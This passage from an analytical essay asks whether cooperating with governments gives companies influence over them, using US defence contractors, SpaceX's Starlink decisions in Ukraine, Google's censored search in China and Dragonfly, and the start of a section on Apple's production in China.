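| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The count is a little dated because it lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as launch companies, although SpaceX had been winning military launch contracts since 2016.

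The Pentagon has so few suppliers that it often can't hold a real competition. From 2012 to 2021, about 54 percent of its contract spending went to contracts with at least two bidders. For aircraft, ships, vehicles and other major equipment, the share has historically been 15 to 40 percent.

A company can also make itself hard to replace after winning a contract. Under rules from the mid-1980s, whoever paid to develop a part generally controls the technical data for it. If a contractor pays for a few components of an aircraft that the government otherwise financed, the government can't give a rival all the data it needs to maintain the aircraft. Officials call the result "Swiss cheese" data rights. According to the Department of Defense, industry requested these rules and has long supported them.

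This is a documented case of the industry shaping a state decision that still binds the Pentagon four decades later. It is also the kind of influence Stigler described, in which companies obtain a rule that protects them from competitors. The companies' gains from consolidation are less clear. The department acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices. One possible reason is that the department is often the only customer, so a company that overcharges has no other buyer if the department cuts its order.

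### Officials who join the companies

In 2019 fourteen large contractors employed 1,718 people who had recently been senior or acquisition officials at the Defense Department. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, counted them by matching the department's personnel records with tax data (*Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, 2021). About 94 percent had worked in acquisition, for example as programme managers or contracting officers, and 75 were retired generals or admirals. Raytheon Technologies employed the most, 315, followed by Northrop Grumman with 289 and General Dynamics with 287. Four companies that mainly sold the military ordinary goods and services employed ten or fewer each.

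These 1,718 people were under 2 percent of the roughly 100,000 such officials who left between 2014 and 2019. Ten contractors gave GAO staff lists that included 816 former officials, but GAO found 1,149 at the same ten companies.

An earlier GAO count found 2,435 such officials at 52 contractors in 2006, according to *Brass Parachutes*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That count covered far more companies, so the two numbers don't show a trend. POGO also counted people in jobs closer to influence. It documented 645 cases of officials going to work for major contractors, nearly 90 percent of them as lobbyists, according to Government Executive's *Latest Count of 'Revolving Door' Defense Contractors Names Names* (2018).

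The law permanently bars former officials from representing a company on a contract they worked on personally and substantially. Retired generals and admirals must wait one or two years, depending on rank, before doing certain kinds of lobbying. GAO reported only a handful of known violations in the previous decade, although the Pentagon's inspector general does not keep a tally.

These counts of who works where can't show that any decision changed. A retired colonel who knows how the Army writes its requirements may simply help a company write a better bid. GAO also noted that the Pentagon benefits because it can communicate more easily with contractors who know how it works.

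The clearest case of a changed decision is Boeing's tanker lease. Darleen Druyun was one of the Air Force's top acquisition officials until she joined Boeing in 2003. In 2004 she admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate for a lease of 100 Boeing tankers, partly as a "parting gift" to her future employer. Boeing had also hired her daughter and her daughter's fiancé at her request. She got nine months in prison, and Congress stopped the lease. Boeing clearly gained influence, at least for a while, by giving jobs to an official and her family. Nothing in the case suggests that its record as a supplier would have got it the same price.

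### Jobs in 44 states

Two aircraft programmes that came up for cancellation in 2009 give a rough test of the theory about congressional districts. In April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed to stop buying the F-22, a Lockheed Martin stealth fighter, at 187 aircraft, although the Air Force had wanted 381. He also proposed to end purchases of the C-17, a Boeing cargo plane. Lockheed claimed that the F-22 supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, and Boeing claimed that the C-17 supported more than 30,000 jobs in 43 states.

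Congress kept the C-17 in production for another year by spending $2.5 billion on ten planes the Pentagon had not requested, after the Senate voted down John McCain's attempt to remove the money. This is strong evidence of influence over purchases, since the written plan called for no more C-17s. Boeing had failed to persuade the Pentagon but succeeded with legislators, who wanted the jobs.

The F-22 did worse. A Senate committee had added $1.75 billion for seven more, and in July 2009 the full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money. The F-22's jobs were spread across about as many states as the C-17's, so the spread can't explain the different result. President Obama had threatened to veto the whole defence bill over the F-22, whereas he only objected to the C-17s. Lockheed also fought less hard than it might have. Two weeks after Gates's announcement, its chief financial officer told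 analysts that the company would accept the decision. At the same time, Gates was raising the next year's order for the F-35, another Lockheed fighter, from 14 to 30.

Lockheed could not have kept the F-22 line open by selling abroad. Japan was interested, but Congress had prohibited exports since 1998. The U.S. government was therefore the only legal buyer, and it also controlled the F-35 program, on which Lockheed's future in fighters depended. Lockheed delivered the last F-22 in 2012.

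### The fighter that Northrop paid for

The F-20 had no production line and few jobs for Congress to defend. In 1980 the Carter administration did not want to sell the best American fighters to most friendly countries, so it encouraged companies to develop a simpler fighter for export at their own expense. Northrop developed the F-20 from its older F-5, flew it in 1982, and eventually spent about $1.2 billion on it.

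By then the policy had changed. The Reagan administration let countries such as Pakistan, South Korea and Venezuela buy General Dynamics' F-16, which foreign air forces preferred because the US Air Force flew it. Taiwan was probably the most promising customer, but Reagan refused to sell it a new fighter because China objected. Two of the three F-20s that Northrop had built crashed on demonstration tours or while preparing for one, killing both pilots, which probably also hurt sales.

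Northrop's remaining hope of selling the F-20 was the US Air Force. In October 1986 the Air Force decided instead to modify older F-16s to defend American airspace, and Northrop cancelled the F-20 a few weeks later without delivering one to a customer.

Northrop made a concession in the full sense, building an aircraft that suited the government's export policy and taking on all the risk, and got only encouragement in return. The case resembles hold-up because Northrop had already spent its money when the terms changed, but the government wasn't trying to get a better price. Officials had diplomatic and military reasons to change course, and they had promised Northrop nothing that would stop them. The company survived partly because the government was also paying it to develop the B-2 stealth bomber.

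Ordinary competition partly explains the F-20's failure, as a defender of cooperation could argue. But Northrop had designed the plane for a market that Washington controlled, and the company's standing with Washington did not keep that market open.

### Payouts and pay in 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump tried to change how the contractors use their profits. In his order, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, he accused them of putting investors' returns ahead of the troops. He required that, within 60 days, future contracts include a ban on share buybacks and other payouts to shareholders while a company is underperforming. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which tends to raise their price.

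Under future contracts, executives' bonuses must depend on on-time delivery and higher production rather than short-term financial results, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration would also consider withdrawing its help with foreign sales from companies that underperform, and it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to reconsider the "safe harbor" rules that protect them. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the order neither defines underperformance nor sets any measure of it. That leaves officials a lot of discretion, and a cautious company might cut its payouts without waiting for a definition.

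Companies seem to have been cautious. Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon Technologies), Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics together spent 36 percent less on buybacks and dividends in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*. The figure comes from the staff of Senators Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren, who want to write the order into law and so had an interest in showing that it works. It covers only one quarter, and many of the companies were also investing more in factories, which they might have done anyway as demand grew. Still, a drop that large just after the order is hard to attribute to chance.

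Lockheed Martin (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $20.7 billion, up 11 percent from a year earlier, so the order did not make the companies poor. The government could impose terms on payouts while still buying more.

The companies had plenty of access in these months. BAE Systems, Boeing, Honeywell Aerospace, Lockheed Martin and RTX sent representatives to a White House meeting in March (Jamison 2026, *White House Plans Meeting With Defense CEOs to Accelerate Weapons Production*). The administration planned another for June, when it was still pressing them to put production ahead of shareholders (CBS News, *Trump expected to meet with defense contractors Wednesday amid Iran peace talks*). Nothing public shows that the meetings softened the order. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put limits on buybacks into its annual defence bill (Jamison 2026, *Senate Panel Advances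 NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). The companies again hoped to win in Congress, and in August Lee and Warren complained that the industry was fighting to have the limits removed.

A second order, in November 2026, affects that route by requiring federal contractors to check with the White House before they respond to requests from Congress (CBS News, *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*). They must withhold whatever the administration considers privileged or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*). The order concerns requests for information and does not ban lobbying. But a contractor that has privately told a committee why a programme is in trouble, in the hope of more money, will now have to consider that the White House may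 see its answers.

### Companies that sued

Two newer companies got into the business by suing the military. In April 2014 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sued the Air Force over its plan to buy 36 rocket cores without competition from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that then had a near monopoly on launching military satellites. In January 2015 SpaceX dropped the suit and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition, though the alliance kept its order. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for military launches that May. In April 2016 it awarded the company an $82.7 million contract to launch a GPS satellite.

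SpaceX sued the Air Force again in 2019, this time because it had received none of the money the Air Force gave three competitors to develop rockets. It lost in 2020. But while the suit was pending, the Air Force chose SpaceX for 40 percent of its next batch of major launches, so suing evidently didn't disqualify it.

Palantir, which makes data analysis software, sued the Army in June 2016 over its plan to have a contractor build a new intelligence system from scratch. Palantir argued that a 1994 law favouring commercial products required officials to consider existing ones first. The judge agreed in October 2016 and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had complied. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and in March 2019 the Army picked Palantir over Raytheon for the work, worth more than $800 million. By 2025 Palantir had an agreement with the Army worth up to $10 billion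 over ten years.

Both results meet the standard for a changed decision better than most claims about influence do, because the Army and the Air Force had written plans and the companies forced them to do something else. Probably neither plan would have changed without a lawsuit or something like it. Palantir had lobbied for years and had allies in Congress, and the Army still planned to exclude it.

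The comparison is limited because these companies were fighting for the right to sell to the military, so they hardly count as examples of refusal. The cases do suggest that a company can sue a government agency and soon become one of its main suppliers if it has a good product and a law to rely on. Weaker companies that sued and then quietly lost business would be harder to find.

### The threat to SpaceX

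Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led the administration's effort to cut federal spending. He left the government at the end of May 2025 and publicly attacked the president's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, the only American craft then regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew that threat within hours.

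The administration looked into cancelling SpaceX's contracts. According to The Wall Street Journal, an official at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to list what they bought from the company. Officials concluded that they could not cancel most of the contracts because the work was vital to the Pentagon and NASA. The administration has published no report of the review, so this account relies on what people familiar with it told the newspaper.

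The government had alternatives to SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force had assigned 28 of 54 future launches to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and 7 to Blue Origin. But the other companies were slower or had flown much less, and none could soon replace SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft.

The review is good evidence that SpaceX had become too hard to replace, meaning the firm had captured the agency. That protected the company from punishment, but neither it nor Musk's closeness to the president gave him a say in the decision he cared about. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

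### Who decides how weapons are used

Most of this influence is over what the government buys, from whom and on what terms. Whether companies also gain a say in how the military uses their products is a separate question. Some companies, now including AI companies, justify military work by claiming to have such a say.

A maker of aircraft or bombs normally has no control after delivery, because the government owns the weapon, chooses the targets and decides which other countries may buy it. Companies do lobby for foreign sales. Raytheon lobbied for sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, and in 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to get about $8 billion of arms sales past Congress. The administration cited the threat from Iran and might well have acted without Raytheon's lobbying. In any case, Raytheon wanted fewer restrictions on the use of its product.

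Documented cases of an American weapons maker persuading the Pentagon to use a weapon more sparingly are hard to find. The companies' files have mostly stayed closed, so this lack of cases is weaker evidence than it was for the telegraph companies. Textron offers a partial test. In 2016 it announced that it would stop making cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. It gave commercial rather than moral reasons, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. Its departure had no visible effect on policy. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its plan to stop using older cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine.

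A company that runs a service is in a different position because it can switch the service off. SpaceX's Starlink satellites have carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. That September, Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol in Crimea, and Musk refused because he feared a nuclear response. At the time he was giving Ukraine the service for free, without a military contract, according to Fortune (2023). The US military later began paying for it. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall concluded that future contracts should state plainly that the military might use what it buys in war, so that suppliers would have no say over its use.

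In early 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, showed Musk evidence that Russian forces were putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. SpaceX first imposed a speed limit and then cut off every unregistered terminal at the front, and Russian communications collapsed within hours, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Here a state persuaded a company to change how its product worked in a war, whereas the seat-at-the-table argument is that a company gains influence over the state by cooperating with it.

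SpaceX's terms also restrict the use of ordinary Starlink on weapons, for which it has a military version called Starshield. According to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims US Military Used Starlink In Suicide Drones*, SpaceX pushed the Pentagon during the 2026 war with Iran to pay much more for the satellite links on the military's LUCAS attack drones, and the Pentagon objected and then agreed. The Pentagon denied that account, and Musk blamed the drones' manufacturer for using the wrong service, as Gizmodo reported. If Reuters was right, SpaceX had enough power over the Pentagon to raise the price. Nobody has reported that it asked for any limit on what the drones attacked.

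The most serious dispute came in October 2026, when Ukrainian units' terminals slowed down or failed without warning. Musk said on 24 October that SpaceX had restricted Starlink because Ukraine was using a civilian service for offensive drone strikes, which violated its terms. According to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, Musk said that the US government, by contrast, owns and controls Starshield and dictates any limits on it. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to slow Starshield had come from inside the White House. A senior US official denied that the president had asked for it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had nothing to do with Starlink's decisions.

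Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop its strikes on Russian oil facilities, which he blamed for high diesel prices before the midterm elections, so the restrictions suited him whoever ordered them. Zelensky announced on 24 October that speeds were back to what Ukraine needed, and he thanked Congress, the State Department, the president and the press. Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction* reported that the disruption lasted more than a week. Ukrainian officials told other reporters that Starlink still had a limit of 100 miles per hour.

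If Musk's account is right, SpaceX can limit how an army fights, at least when a foreign army uses its commercial service. It did this by controlling the satellites, without having to persuade anyone in Washington. Musk said the company has no such control over the military service that the Pentagon pays for. If the officials who spoke to Reuters were right, the White House used SpaceX's system to restrain an ally. Nine senators from both parties have asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

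## Google in China, 2002 to 2018

Google began offering its search engine in Chinese in 2000, but it had no servers or employees in China. Chinese officials had no licence to withdraw and no staff to summon. They could still interfere with the connection, because Chinese internet providers must filter traffic from abroad, a system known outside China as the Great Firewall.

In the autumn of 2002, users in China suddenly could not reach google.com. Google decided against entering the market and accepting Chinese censorship rules in the hope of getting the site back. Access largely returned within about two weeks, as Schrage (2006) later told Congress in *Testimony of Google Inc*. It is unclear why the government relented. Google's refusal did not lead to a lasting ban, but many politically sensitive searches no longer reached its servers, pages loaded slowly, and some users landed on Chinese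 search engines instead.

On 27 January 2006 Google changed course and opened google.cn, a search engine inside China that left out results the government prohibited.

### What Google told Congress

Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, defended the decision at a House hearing on 15 February 2006, where Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco also testified. The chairman, Christopher Smith, opened by accusing American technology companies of a "sickening collaboration" (House Committee on International Relations, *The Internet in China*, 2006).

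Schrage probably gave the fullest public version of the seat-at-the-table argument that any company has offered. Google.com was unreachable from China about 10 percent of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's fell below 30 percent. Google could fix the speed only by running servers inside China, which required a licence that obliged it to censor. It estimated that filtering would remove results from fewer than 2 percent of searches. Schrage said that if Google stayed out, its share would shrink towards zero and Chinese users would depend on companies that might care less about access to information.

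He asked the US government to press Beijing to censor less by treating censorship as a barrier to trade, and he didn't claim that Google would persuade Beijing itself. Google's executives did hope for some influence, though. *Inside Google's China Misfortune* (Levy, 2011), an excerpt from a book based on three years of reporting inside the company, says they expected officials to appreciate the compromise and tolerate quiet pressure to relax the filtering. By contrast, Microsoft's representative told the same hearing that the company did not have "the influence or leverage" to make China change its rules, but argued for staying because Chinese users would be worse off without its services (Krumholtz, 2006, *Congressional Testimony (Oral Version)*).

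Google.cn comes out ahead in Google's comparison partly because all searches count equally. Out of 1,000 searches, a 10 percent outage stops 100, while the filter affects fewer than 20. But most of the 100 would have been about topics such as weather, games and local businesses, which Baidu could also answer, while the filtered searches included most of what the government wanted to hide. However, the firewall already stopped many political searches on google.com, so users who wanted forbidden material lost little when google.cn opened. The main gain was a faster and better search engine for ordinary purposes, which is useful but does little to weaken censorship.

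### Three safeguards and a promise

Google added three safeguards. It told users whenever it had removed results from a page. It kept services that hold personal data, such as Gmail and its blogging tool, out of China. It also left the unfiltered Chinese version of google.com running alongside google.cn.

The second of these was a response to what had happened to Yahoo. In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about the email account of Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent foreign websites a copy of official instructions on how to report sensitive subjects. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said that it had to obey Chinese law, which Powell (2010), in *Google's gutsy move*, called accurate "if depressingly" so. Yahoo later settled a lawsuit brought by Shi's relatives. Human Rights Watch counted four government critics, including Shi, whom Chinese courts convicted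 after Yahoo handed over their data. Another, Li Zhi, was sentenced to eight years for writing about corrupt local officials.

Schrage also promised that Google would watch conditions in China, including new laws, and would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its aims. He gave no date for a review and did not say what would count as failure.

Smith had mentioned a better model in his opening statement, the Sullivan Principles for American companies in South Africa. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who sat on the board of General Motors, wrote them in 1977. Companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces, pay Black and white employees equally for equal work, and train Black managers. A consulting firm graded them each year. Sullivan later added a duty to work against the apartheid laws. In 1985 he gave the South African government two years to end apartheid,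 and when it did not, he called on American companies to leave.

The principles improved conditions for some workers but probably did little to change the government's policy, and many companies ignored Sullivan's call. Critics had said that the principles gave companies an excuse to stay. But Sullivan had committed in advance to a test that the principles could fail, and he accepted the result. Google's promise left its executives free to negotiate each new demand.

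### The years of cooperation

*New Book on Google Shows Gaffes in China* (2011) reports that when Google opened for business in China, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said it had "5,000 years of patience" there. Google had received its licence in December 2005, but Chinese officials soon declared it invalid because they were unsure whether Google was an internet service or a news portal, which foreigners could not run. Google got the licence back only in June 2007, after a year and a half of talks.

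Google did much of the censoring itself. It built a blacklist by checking which sites the firewall blocked, according to the Institute of Network Cultures' *Googlized Censorship Research* (2009). When a ministry asked it to remove ten items, it typically removed seven and hoped this would settle the matter, Levy reports. Sometimes it quietly restored links after a few days or weeks, and a committee met every five months to make sure Google was filtering as little as possible. Jun Liu, an engineering director in China, called this "trench warfare" and believed it was moving the country towards democracy.

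The effort did make a difference to users. In the summer of 2006 Human Rights Watch tested whether search engines in China would show 25 websites, most of them politically sensitive:

| Search engine | Sites it showed, out of 25 | Notice about missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Google.cn | 17 | Yes, on the affected pages |
| Microsoft's MSN | 15, plus inner pages of 5 others | Yes, on most affected pages |
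| Yahoo China | 8, plus parts of 2 others | From 27 July, the same notice on every page |
| Baidu | Offered a direct link to each site, which the firewall then blocked | No |

In this test and another that used keywords, Google and MSN gave users more information than Baidu, while Yahoo gave about as much as Baidu. The samples were small and results sometimes changed within a day. But Baidu was still censoring more thoroughly than google.cn in August 2009, according to *Chinese official calls Chinese internet open in response to Google* by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. Google had therefore been right that its likely replacement would censor more.

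That advantage also annoyed officials, who saw that Google removed less than its Chinese rivals. In 2008, before the Beijing Olympics, the government demanded that Google also censor the Chinese version of google.com, for users anywhere in the world. According to Levy, other search engines, including Microsoft's, agreed to such demands. Google stalled, hoping officials would relax after the Games, but the demands became broader and more frequent.

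In 2009 Li Changchun, the Communist Party's propaganda chief, found that he could search google.com in Chinese, according to NDTV's *Cables discuss vast hacking by a China that fears the web*, a New York Times report on leaked American diplomatic cables. A search for his own name returned results critical of him. Li then demanded that Google remove the link from google.cn to google.com and ordered three state-owned telecommunications companies to stop doing business with Google. One of them was a mobile operator, and mobile internet was Google's "big bet" in China, according to TheJournal.ie. Google refused to remove the link, which it described as one of three conditions of its agreement with China. The cables rely on what contacts told the embassy, so some details may be wrong.

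In June 2009, officials from three ministries summoned Google's managers to a hotel and showed them that the search box was suggesting pornographic terms. The officials said they had already warned Google twice and would now punish it.

Google made some commercial gains in its four years in China. Its share of searches was about 31 percent in early 2010, against 64 percent for Baidu, so it had apparently stopped the decline that Schrage described, although the figures come from different sources. It also recovered its licence and won permission for a shorter address, g.cn. No published account describes a Chinese censorship rule that changed because Google was there.

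*The Real Lessons from the Google-China Spat* (Pei, 2010) explains the government's attitude in terms close to Vernon's obsolescing bargain. In 1979 China badly needed foreign money, technology and management skills, so it gave foreign companies generous terms. By 2010 it held $2.3 trillion in foreign currency and had Baidu, which was easier to control than Google. But the theory fits Google less well, because the government had never courted the company much. Google also kept supplying new technology, which should have protected it under the theory. It didn't, probably because officials cared more about controlling search than about how well it worked.

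### The break in 2010

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. *Google's new approach to China* (Cameron, 2010), a mailing-list message, reproduces the post in which Google announced this on 12 January 2010. At least twenty other large companies had suffered similar attacks. Google believed that one of the hackers' main aims was to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers got into only two accounts and saw subject lines and account details, not the messages. Separately, Google found that outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of activists in China, the United States and Europe, probably by tricking the activists or infecting their computers.

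Keeping Gmail out of China had protected its users from Chinese legal orders but not from hackers. Levy reports that the attack's sophistication and targets pointed to the government. A leaked diplomatic cable traced it to members of the Politburo, but the person quoted in the cable told The New York Times that he had never said so. China denied involvement.

Google's executives argued for weeks. Sergey Brin, a co-founder who was born in the Soviet Union, had wanted to stop censoring since 2008, and his co-founder Larry Page joined him. Schmidt disagreed and lost. In the post, Google quoted the promise Schrage had made in 2006 and said it would talk to the government about running an unfiltered search engine legally, "if at all". Google did eventually keep its promise to reconsider, but an attack on its own systems seems to have mattered more than any earlier increase in censorship.

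Officials met Google on 29 January and 25 February 2010. According to what the government told Xinhua (*China*, 2010), they said Google was welcome if it obeyed Chinese law, and that leaving would be "its own affair". In March, Google wrote in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the government had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On Hirschman's account, Google's credible threat to leave should have helped it, but the company gained nothing in these talks, presumably because officials thought they could do without it.

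On 22 March Google stopped censoring and began sending google.cn's visitors to its site in Hong Kong, which Chinese censorship law did not cover. Google had told Congress that the filtering was an experiment, but a Chinese official accused the company of having "violated its written promise" to filter results.

Google's licence was due for renewal on 30 June, and officials told the company that they would not renew it if the automatic redirection continued. Without the licence, Google would "effectively go dark in China", the company wrote in a post quoted in CircleID's *Google License to Operate in China Renewed*. Google replaced the redirection with a page on google.cn that linked to the Hong Kong site, so users had to make one extra click. In July the government renewed the licence with the note "Approved after Rectification". Google's local operator had pledged to provide no illegal content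 and to accept supervision, according to Xinhua's *China confirms Google's operation license renewed* (2010).

Google had some success. A year earlier Li had demanded that it remove a link to uncensored search, and now the government licensed a page that consisted largely of such a link. Google also kept its engineers and sales staff in the country. But the government gave up little, because the firewall still filtered mainland users' access to the Hong Kong site. ChinaFile's *Google Confronts the Great Firewall* described how a search there for the Chinese name of the Yangtze River ended in an error page, probably because the name contains the surname of Jiang Zemin, a former president. In 2014 China blocked nearly all of Google's services.

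### Whether the notices changed other companies

When Google stopped censoring in January 2010, the editor of Index on Censorship, a British free speech group, said that its notices about removed results had already had "a direct impact" on other search engines in China (Index on Censorship (2010)). If so, Google's presence benefited people beyond its own users. People can't learn from a notice what is missing, but they can learn that results were removed, which the government would often rather hide.

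The dates fit, up to a point. Google showed notices that results were missing from the start in January 2006. In February there was some pressure to remove them, according to Search Engine Watch's *New York Times Magazine's Deep Look At Google, Censorship & China*. By that summer MSN had notices too, and Yahoo China added one in late July. Baidu had none in August 2006, but by May 2014 it was telling users that some results were missing "in accordance with relevant laws", as a screenshot on the Independent Chinese PEN Center's site shows.

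Google was probably one of several reasons Yahoo and Baidu added their notices. Yahoo was facing strong criticism at home, and Human Rights Watch thought this might have prompted its notice. Baidu had years to add its notice for its own reasons. Yahoo's notice was also of little use because it appeared on every page, whatever the user had searched for.

Google's notices telling users that search results had been removed are still the best candidate for influence in its case. The government evidently tolerated them, though it could have banned them. But they mostly influenced Google's competitors, and no state decision is known to have changed. Any influence they had also came from Google doing slightly less than officials might have liked.

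### The companies that stayed

Microsoft kept its search engine in China and renamed it Bing in 2009. *Missing Links* (2023), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tested what Bing and seven Chinese platforms censored. The researchers submitted names and news text, isolated the words that triggered censorship, and estimated how many web pages each banned combination of words would affect.

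Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall, because Baidu filtered more pornography, illegal goods and other crime, but Bing censored more on politics and religion. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for "Xi", the surname of China's leader, many of them aimed at puns and insults. Bing had one rule, which restricted every search containing the character. For sensitive searches, both companies showed results only from websites they had approved, mostly official or state-approved news, and Bing approved fewer sites on average.

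In 2006 Microsoft's search engine showed users more than Baidu did, but by 2023 Bing was the worse choice for political information. The two studies used different methods, so they don't measure a trend exactly. Still, the argument that a worse local company would replace a departing foreign one assumes that the foreign company will remain more scrupulous, and in Bing's case it didn't. Fear may be part of the explanation. A foreign company has more to lose from one missed phrase and may be less sure what officials will tolerate, so a blunt rule is easier and safer.

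Compliance didn't give Microsoft much security either. In December 2021 a Chinese regulator made Bing turn off search suggestions in China for a week. Microsoft told Congress in 2006 that it followed Chinese restrictions only as far as the law required. But weeks before the hearing, it had shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, who wrote about press freedom, after what Smith called an informal request. Zhao ranked Google as the most ethical of the American search companies in China, followed by Microsoft, and called Yahoo a "sell out".

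LinkedIn, the professional network, opened a Chinese version in 2014 and agreed to hide prohibited content. Microsoft bought the company in 2016. In 2021 the internet regulator punished LinkedIn for failing to control political posts and stopped it from signing up new members for 30 days. The same year LinkedIn hid the profiles of several American journalists and academics from users in China. That October it announced that it would close the Chinese version, citing "a significantly more challenging operating environment". It replaced the service with a job-listing app that had no news feed, and closed the app in 2023.

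In 2005 Yahoo gave its Chinese business and $1 billion to the Chinese company Alibaba for a stake of about 40 percent, and the part it kept was eventually worth tens of billions of dollars. Yahoo could have made the same investment without handing over anyone's email, and nobody has shown that its cooperation softened a policy or shortened a prisoner's sentence. Yahoo stopped offering services in mainland China in November 2021.

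None of these companies seems to have gained any influence over Chinese censorship that Google lost by leaving. Apple also stayed, but its position is different because it makes most of its products in China.

### What leaving cost

Some Google employees thought leaving was a mistake. Julie Zhu, who handled relations with the government, told the executives they should have kept fighting. Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google China until 2009, argued that the country had become more open over decades and that the next generation of leaders, due in less than two years, would be more progressive.

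Lee's forecast was wrong. Xi Jinping took over the party in November 2012, and the government tightened control of the internet. Citizen Lab lists new categories of banned material in rules from 2019 and 2020, such as anything that harms the image of revolutionary heroes. Google might have slowed this a little by staying, but Microsoft and LinkedIn stayed, and there is no sign that they slowed it.

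Google's departure hurt Chinese users. A witness told the USCC (2010), a commission that advises Congress on China, that Google's exit left the search market open to Baidu. MIT's *Should Google stay in China?* (2010) reports that at a panel in April 2010, a business professor named Huang said the top three results on Baidu used to be paid advertisements and now the top ten were. He admitted that he had no study to cite, and Google had been gone for only a month. But concern about Baidu's advertising was justified. In 2016 Chinese authorities investigated the company after the death of a student who had accused it of ranking results by what advertisers paid, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center. This fits Schrage's 2006 warning that Chinese companies would feel less pressure to improve without Google.

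The censors may also have gained confidence from the episode. In the spring of 2010 the State Council Information Office, which oversaw online content, reported to China's leaders that the web was "fundamentally controllable", partly because of "the Google incident". NDTV attributes this account to one of the embassy's Chinese contacts. The office had an interest in praising its own work, and it also credited other measures, such as requiring people to register under their real names.

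Other Western companies gave Google's refusal almost no support because they feared retaliation or thought Google had humiliated the government, as Pei observed within weeks. But American diplomats reported that Google's defiance had made it attractive to Chinese users, "like the forbidden fruit", while Baidu suddenly looked like a dull state company (Governance Now's *Cables link Chinese officials to Google penetration*). Google could do little with this popularity once the firewall had cut off its users.

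Google therefore lost most of a large market when it left, and its users lost access to a better search engine. Google probably did not lose influence over the government, because four years of cooperation had given it almost none.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept reported that Google was secretly building another censored search engine for China, an app codenamed Dragonfly. Work had begun in 2017. The app would have left out websites that the firewall blocked and returned no results for some sensitive searches. According to later reports, a prototype linked each person's searches to a phone number.

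Eight years after withdrawing from China, Google was preparing to return on worse terms than those it had rejected. The plan still included one of the safeguards Schrage had described in 2006, the notice about missing results. But it tied search histories to phone numbers, and Google had once refused to keep that kind of personal data within reach of the Chinese police. Users in China could also no longer open google.com.

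Google's reasoning had changed less. In October 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a conference that the company could serve "well over 99 percent" of the queries it would receive in China. This repeats Schrage's 2 percent argument and has the same weakness.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter in August saying they needed to know more about what they were building. Some resigned, including research scientist Jack Poulson. In November employees published an open letter calling on Google to cancel the project. They had reason to think protest could work, because a few months earlier Google had decided not to renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven after similar employee protests. Human rights groups and members of Congress from both parties also objected, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to stop.

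The Intercept reported in December that the company's privacy staff had discovered that Dragonfly's engineers were using search data from a Chinese website Google owned, without the usual review. The engineers lost access to the data, and work on the project largely stopped. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended it. China had never approved the app. Its position in 2018, according to the party's main newspaper, was that Google could come back if it obeyed the law. Officials had told the company the same thing in early 2010.

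## Apple in China, 2000s to 2026

Google could leave China in 2010 because it stood to lose little there besides customers. Apple also has customers in China, but it relies on other companies' factories there to make most of its iPhones. Chinese officials have valued the jobs, exports and skills this work brought. If any foreign technology firm could get those officials to listen by being useful, it should have been Apple.

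### How production moved

In the mid-1990s Apple still ran its own factories. After Tim Cook took over operations in 1998, Apple closed or sold most of them and paid contract manufacturers instead. The most important contractor was Foxconn, a Taiwanese company with very large plants on the mainland. Chinese cities competed for the work. The New York Times reported in 2016 that officials in Zhengzhou had given Foxconn more than $1.5 billion towards a factory and workers' housing, and paid it bonuses for exports. The plant could make 500,000 iPhones a day.

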